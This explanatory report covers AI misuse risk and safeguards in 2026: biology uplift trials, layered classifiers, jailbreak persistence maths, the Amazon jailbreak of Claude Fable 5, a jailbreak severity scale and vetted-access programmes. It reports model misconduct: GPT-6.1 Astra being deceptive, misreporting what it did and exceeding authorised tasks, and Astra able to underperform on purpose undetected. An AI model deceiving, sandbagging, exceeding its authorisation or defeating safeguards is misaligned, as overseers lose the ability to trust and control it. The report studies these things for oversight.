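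By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. The absence of such reports after five days is encouraging, but intruders who want to steal data have good reason to stay unnoticed for longer than that. The case also shows why it is hard to attribute harm to a release. The same kind of model can help a researcher find a flaw and help an attacker exploit it after the leak, and the flaws were in PHP before either of them looked. Even if there had been mass attacks, investigators would have had to work out whether AI caused them or only brought forward a discovery that someone would have made anyway.

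### The biology trial of 2025

Biology has no comparable stream of incidents, so the evidence has to come more from trials and tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus.

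Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of a task before failing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than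 any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to watch than to read about.

The low completion rates make the headline result less informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

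The trial's age is a bigger limitation. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. People now have better models and more practice with them. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, so even a participant who completed every task would have been far from able to make a weapon alone.

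For tasks done entirely on a computer, however, Scale Labs, the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers found that novices with AI consistently beat novices who had only internet search, and beat trained experts on several tests. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' findings and suggests that AI makes up for a lack of knowledge faster than for a lack of practical skill.

### What developers found in 2026

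Companies now test models mainly on whether they can supply that missing practical judgement. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 322 virology questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Astra scored 56%, while 36 virologists had averaged 22%. It exceeded OpenAI's expert-based thresholds on three of four such tests, although OpenAI thinks two of them may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, a level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Astra was below all four thresholds for the Critical level, which concerns help with new kinds of threat.

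Safety training has made these scores harder to interpret. On one test, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, but its score would have been 90% if OpenAI had counted every refusal as a correct answer. Its true ability is somewhere between the two. A jailbreak might bypass the refusals, so the higher figure is the prudent estimate of what users could get from the model.

Anthropic draws a similar line between known weapons (the lower threshold, CB-1) and novel ones (the higher threshold, CB-2). It placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

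Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on demanding research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

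In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that conclusion but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The objection is fair, because a saving of 15 days is a large uplift by any ordinary standard, and the verdict rests on the experts' view that the resulting plans would not work. If a later model fixed that weakness, the same time saving would be much more dangerous.

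A model may also do worse on a test than it could. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to do so, and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Both findings make a low score less reassuring, though neither shows that a model hid its knowledge of biology.

### Whether public release has increased harm

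The tests show that the ability to cause harm has risen greatly, especially in hacking. It is much less certain that public releases have increased actual harm. Attackers have used public models in real operations, so releases have probably caused some additional harm, but the amount is unknown. The usual method of measuring it is to compare attacks before and after a release, which detects only large effects.

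Suppose police and security firms record an average of 20 serious cyberattacks a month, with the number varying only by chance. If a release doubled the rate, investigators could probably tell within about six weeks by comparing the count with that of a similar period before the release. If it raised the rate by 10%, to 22 a month, they would need nearly seven years of data from both before and after the release to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Developers release new models every few months, so investigators could not isolate the effect of one release for that long. Real attack counts are also less regular, because one criminal group can cause a cluster of attacks and victims often don't report them.

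Even a clear rise in attacks would not show what caused it. GPT-5.5 was public while Mythos Preview was restricted, and an attack during those weeks might have involved either model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Defenders get new models too, so a flat attack rate could mean that a release made little difference or that it helped both sides equally. Better detection can also increase the number of recorded attacks while the true number falls.

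The record is less informative for biological attacks. If a model has been public for three months and nobody has used it in such an attack, that record alone cannot rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, a true rate as high as 12 a year. Nobody believes the rate is close to that high, but the reasons come from knowledge of how difficult the attacks are and how rarely people attempt them.

Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some of the missing evidence can be obtained. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links the misuse that developers see to the attacks that security firms investigate, though it would still miss people who run downloaded models on their own computers. They also want developers to report uplift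 for each model. New trials could use current models and include experienced attackers, who may gain more than novices because they can recognise a model's mistakes.

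## Safeguards on models that the developer hosts

Safeguards on a hosted model lower the share of misuse attempts that get through, which was 20% in the worked example of expected harm. The real share is hard to estimate because it depends on how often an attacker tries and what the developer does after each failure.

### One request, layer by layer

Someone who wants Claude Fable 5 to find a flaw in a hospital's booking software and write a program to exploit it first needs an account. The developer can monitor and ban accounts, but an account reveals little about a new customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when US export controls barred foreign nationals from using the model in June, the company had to suspend it for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. People can also open accounts under false names. Anthropic's *Made with Fable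 5.1* describes industrial-scale distillation, in which rivals use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

The request then reaches the model, which Anthropic has trained to decline dangerous work. This training stops many people who ask openly, but it is weaker against jailbreaks and against requests that would be legitimate from someone else. A security firm hired by the hospital, for example, might send the same request. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and usually the model's only evidence of either is what the user says.

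Classifiers check the conversation separately from the model. They can stop a request before the model answers it, or catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

A second layer helps most when it fails on different requests from the first. If the model refused 90% of harmful requests and a classifier independently caught 99% of the rest, only 1 in 1,000 would get through. The true figure would probably be higher, because attackers look for prompts that get past both layers. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to make them less likely to miss the same requests.

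When one of Fable's classifiers fires, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers the request and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic considers this far better for users than a refusal, and it makes false alarms less disruptive. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models, a restriction it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised after complaints and made the restriction visible.

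Checks on single requests can miss a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking steps across several sessions or accounts. Developers therefore search stored traffic for patterns that connect these steps, though they may find a pattern only after the harm has occurred. Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers.

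Storing data also reduces customers' privacy. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system in which business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention. Review by the customer is better suited to catching a rogue employee than to catching a company that is itself the attacker.

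The last layer is to cut off the user. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how this works for businesses that build on its API. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model. If the business labels each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI may block only one user, after human review and warnings. Without such labels, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal, which matters because OpenAI expects to flag some legitimate security work. A ban doesn't undo help the user has already received, and it works poorly if the user can easily open another account.

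### The safety margin

A classifier has to divide requests that shade gradually from harmless to harmful. Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do in authorised tests.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other available models can already find.
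- **Benign use**, such as debugging a program or installing patches.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it aimed to block everything in the first two categories. It also blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests and, by mistake or out of caution, some benign ones. Anthropic calls these probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A harmful request that looks milder than it is may still fall inside the margin and be blocked. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier will also tend to produce low-risk material rather than dangerous abilities.

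Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it caught.

| Per million requests | 99% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | 99.9% caught, 5% wrongly flagged |
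|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests caught, on average | 99 | 99.9 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 500 |

Even the first classifier, which sounds accurate, raises about 99 false flags for every correct one. A developer that banned people after a single flag would mostly ban innocent customers.

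For every million requests, the wider margin stops 0.9 more harmful ones and adds about 40,000 false alarms, or roughly 44,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how dangerous the harmful requests are. In the earlier worked example, an attempt that got past the safeguards did $10 million of harm on average. If every harmful request were that dangerous, the wider margin would be worthwhile as long as a false alarm cost the user less than about $225. If only 1 in 1,000 were that dangerous, the break-even cost would be about 22 cents. Handing flagged requests to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to justify, since many users will lose only a little quality.

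A second check can remove many of the false alarms. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower reasoning model, which checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. Suppose a second check cleared 98% of the harmless requests that the first classifier in the table flagged and kept the flags on 95% of the harmful ones. About 200 false alarms and 94 correct flags would remain, so nearly one flag in three would be correct. The second check would also let through five harmful requests that the first caught.

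Test results show the same trade-off. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave OpenAI's models a mix of harmless requests and requests it thought they should refuse. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. When Astra failed to refuse, its answer was not necessarily dangerous, because SecureBio had found earlier that such answers vary a good deal in risk.

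Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so false alarms must have affected a smaller share. But the rate varied widely between users. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, so biologists triggered the safeguards constantly, while a novelist might never trigger them.

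Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends that choice by arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut handovers on biology questions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually went through, but professional research in virology or drug design still did not. With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguards then intervened around 60% less per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. At least in these cases, much of the initial margin was a temporary consequence of releasing early.

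### Why a 99% block rate is not enough

An attacker who fails can try again. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Software can make 300 attempts quickly, so a 99% block rate on its own would only delay a determined person. The table is a rough guide to how fast protection can erode, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which improves their chances, but a classifier may also block nearly identical requests every time. Protection for a particular model could therefore erode much faster or more slowly than in the table.

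Bans change the result because they limit the number of attempts. Suppose each blocked attempt carries a 10% chance that the developer closes the account. The attacker then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban, however patient they are. With five accounts the chance rises to 38%, and with ten to 62%. Bans therefore depend on account checks that make new accounts expensive or slow to get.

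Monitoring helps the developer ban the right people, because a pattern of flags is much stronger evidence of misuse than one flag. An ordinary user whose requests each have a 1% chance of a false alarm will almost never set off five flags in ten requests, whereas an attacker may set off ten. Repeated flags are less reliable evidence against security professionals, whose legitimate work can repeatedly trigger the classifier and look very much like an attack.

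The developers' own tests account for attackers who keep trying. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Fable 5 for 400 turns on simple hacking tasks and let the attacker restart or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. In a comparable OpenAI test with several attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

Persistence is most dangerous when it produces a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of less than $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one for either model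 with these tools would cost more than $14,000.

These figures are a good guide to the differences between companies, but $14,000 is not a guaranteed minimum, because FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and did not use some known kinds of attack. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026; Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The low prices for the other two models also limit how much one company's strong safeguards protect the public, since an attacker whom Anthropic blocks can use a competitor's less protected model if it is capable enough.

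Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

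### The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the model's safeguards, and it imposed export controls that took Fable offline until 1 July. The researchers' technique got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

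Anthropic tested whether the technique let people do anything they couldn't already do. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, allowing routine defensive work but exposing none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

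Beyond the flaws in the Amazon report, government officials feared that people would jailbreak Fable and gain abilities that Anthropic itself had described as highly dangerous, and the report convinced them that this was about to happen, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. That fear had a reasonable basis, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills, and someone had got past part of them within days. Anthropic's comparison showed that the reported results added little to what weaker models offered, but it could not rule out that someone would extend the technique to something worse, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

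Still, the evidence supports Anthropic on the narrower technical question. Nothing in the public account shows Fable doing anything that a weaker public model could not, so blocking Fable did little to keep these results from attackers. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The remaining disagreement is about how much a minor failure should lower confidence in the rest of the system.

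Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases; CyberScoop reported 99.9%. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but without enough detail to help an attacker. This success rate applies to one known technique and does not predict how the classifier will perform against new ones.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable blocked routine defensive work. Anthropic later relaxed its restrictions to let people use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, the main activity in the Amazon report, but requests to develop exploits still go to a weaker model.

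### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that governments and companies had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The draft scores four things:

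1. **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
2. **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
3. **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

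The total determines the jailbreak's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, which ranges from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

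Capability gain is a form of marginal risk, so it changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which reported ones to fix first, but a moving baseline can hide a rise in total risk.

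Based on Anthropic's findings, the Amazon technique would probably count as CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it made Fable do. An agreed scale might therefore have calmed the dispute in June, but would not have settled it. The score describes what a jailbreak has been shown to do, and officials were worried about what might come next.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the draft in August and asked other developers to join in. They objected more generally that companies grade reports about their own models and have a reason to play down the results. They would give the job to an independent clearing house, like the one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Anthropic's new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable addresses part of their criticism. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish once they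 have agreed the timing with the company. Its programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks was still closed at the time, and several other large developers did not accept reports of jailbreaks through their security programmes.

The scale was still unfinished in September, when OpenAI said it was working with industry partners to define a common rating system. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. OpenAI described a different procedure for Astra. It first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked forbidden behaviour, and then how much of the model's hacking ability remained, because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Until companies use the same scale, their claims that no serious jailbreak has been found may not be comparable.

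### How GPT-6 Astra's safeguards differ

OpenAI also combines trained refusal, automated checks and account bans, but with Astra it relies more on the model's own refusals than it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with jailbreak prompts about cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. The tests excluded classifiers and other production safeguards, so the combined system should do better. The comparison also favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise familiar tricks.

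For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer. If their pattern suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to block it. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers instead pass flagged requests to a weaker model. Astra also has a monitor for actions the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data. It checks the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation, but harmful actions may occur before it does.

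One part of OpenAI's automated search for weaknesses before the release used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies, which could see more of the system's decisions than an ordinary user can, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

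The most distinctive change is that Astra's limits depend on the account. OpenAI trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary for users it has flagged as high risk. Under this boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally accept. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for these users, which helps to catch a harmful project spread across several conversations. A user who repeatedly asks for help linking exploits together could therefore lose that help before OpenAI has enough evidence to ban the account.

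Setting stricter limits for suspicious accounts reduces the trade-off in the safety margin, because OpenAI can accept more false alarms for a small group of users without imposing them on everyone. This approach depends on flagging the right people. An attacker who has not yet attracted attention still gets the standard limits, and a security researcher may get the stricter ones. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement by account is coarse and will restrict some valuable defensive work, and it may ask affected users to apply for vetted access.

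## Limiting access to vetted users

Under vetted access, users who show who they are and what they work on get a model that refuses fewer requests. This is the reverse of the stricter limits that OpenAI puts on suspicious accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now use vetted access for hacking skills. If a developer tests a model and decides that its full abilities are too dangerous for general sale, it loosens some safeguards for selected users and monitors what they do. It widens access as it gains confidence in its safeguards.

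### The tests that lead to a restriction

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview after the model proved much better than its predecessor at turning software flaws into working attacks. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thought the caution was warranted this time.

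OpenAI works from a written threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

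Words such as "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, so someone relying only on those tests might have rated the model lower than OpenAI did.

A Critical rating requires OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place during development and before release, but does not require it to keep the model from the public. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release for several weeks while it built these safeguards, then sold the model to the public without its most advanced hacking abilities. It planned to give those abilities to a small group of testers first, and to more defenders later.

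Google was more restrictive with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026 as its most powerful model. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Argon also excels at legal and financial work, but Google at first gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. They received it through Google's Fairwind Program for trusted defenders. Google planned to use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards before expanding access, but gave no date for a general release (BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that subscribers to Google's expensive AI Ultra plan would get access next.

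### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model and Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

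Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Willison checked the project's public records and found a recent fix to code that was about 27 years old. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

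By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

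On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included operators of power, water and healthcare systems, which the first group had largely lacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that a general release would need safeguards that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had.

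A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, relying on a wide safety margin instead of precise safeguards. On the same day, it gave Glasswing members the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, Anthropic can loosen the safeguards for one field at a time. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The model cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

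### How users qualify

Anthropic opened a more systematic route on 6 October, when it expanded its programme for verified security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
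| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. Anthropic reviews each new application to that tier with the US government. Individuals who apply for Defense Access must show a government photo ID. A firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.

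Approved users still face limits. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference, and the biology safeguards stay on. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, and by default it stores users' data to look for misuse. However, organisations that are already exempt from data storage can keep that exemption for internal work, so Anthropic has less evidence of what some of its least restricted users are doing.

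OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, the current name of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In April OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model trained further to be more permissive. It could, for example, analyse a compiled program without its source code, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Daybreak now has a Blue tier for internal defence and a Red tier for advanced authorised work, which needs separate approval and gives access to the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber (OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*).

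OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. These conditions are reasonable, but an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely is hard to measure, so that criterion gives OpenAI a lot of discretion.

A developer can also share a restricted model's results without giving people access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. They cannot prompt the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans to build the model into other companies' security products in the same way. Sharing only the results reduces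 the risk considerably, though a list of flaws in widely used code would still be useful to an attacker who obtained it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided on 28 September 2026 not to release it, because it was worried about the model's own conduct rather than misuse by criminals. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

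Vetting users would have done little about these faults. Even a trustworthy hospital security team that gives a model sensible instructions can suffer if the model exceeds them and then misreports what it did. Withholding the model protects customers, but not the developer's own systems if staff continue to use it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wanted development to be safe whether or not it released a model, but set an extremely high bar for models it shipped to users.

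Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra 6.1 but wanted independent, government-approved regulators to check developers' work, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) also credits OpenAI but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a choice. Their objection is stronger when a company decides to release a model. OpenAI gave up sales by withholding Astra 6.1, so its unfavourable judgement is easier to believe than a favourable one would have been.

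### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

If defenders get a new model first, they can use it to find and fix software flaws, so attackers who later get an equally good model will have fewer to exploit. But the head start only helps with a given flaw if someone finds it, confirms it, writes a patch and gets users to install it before attackers catch up.

AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the rest. Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. These are the figures for 2 November:

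| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Findings reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Findings confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a patch, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about one possible flaw in six, and maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight. If all 629 patches came in the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers patched about 90 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need more than four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports. Some of those reports are probably false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check. But most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer.

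By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws. Anthropic pointed out that they normally have 90 days before it publishes the details, and it thought it had left some patches out of its count because maintainers had released them unannounced. It also acknowledged a shortage of labour, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The 90-day argument is still partly valid, because Anthropic added well over half of the entries in its public ledger of findings after early September.

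Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a security company, is much more critical in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity counted only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every patch it knows of, but even that is small compared with the backlog. Of the 442 published flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. Garrity thinks this undermines the warnings of danger. It could also mean that defenders found these flaws in time, so the low number does not show whether the head start worked.

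The reports also vary in quality. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but reports that go straight to maintainers may be much less reliable. One project is a small sample, but every false alarm takes time the maintainer could have spent on a patch.

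Anthropic says human capacity to check findings remains the bottleneck, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Under its disclosure policy, it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It has also created a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund provides credits for using Claude, but the shortage is mainly of people. The credits will help most if maintainers can automate some of the checking and patching.

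Companies with paid staff can patch flaws faster than overworked volunteers, so a head start is worth more to them. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, so a good deal of repair work does not require a restricted one.

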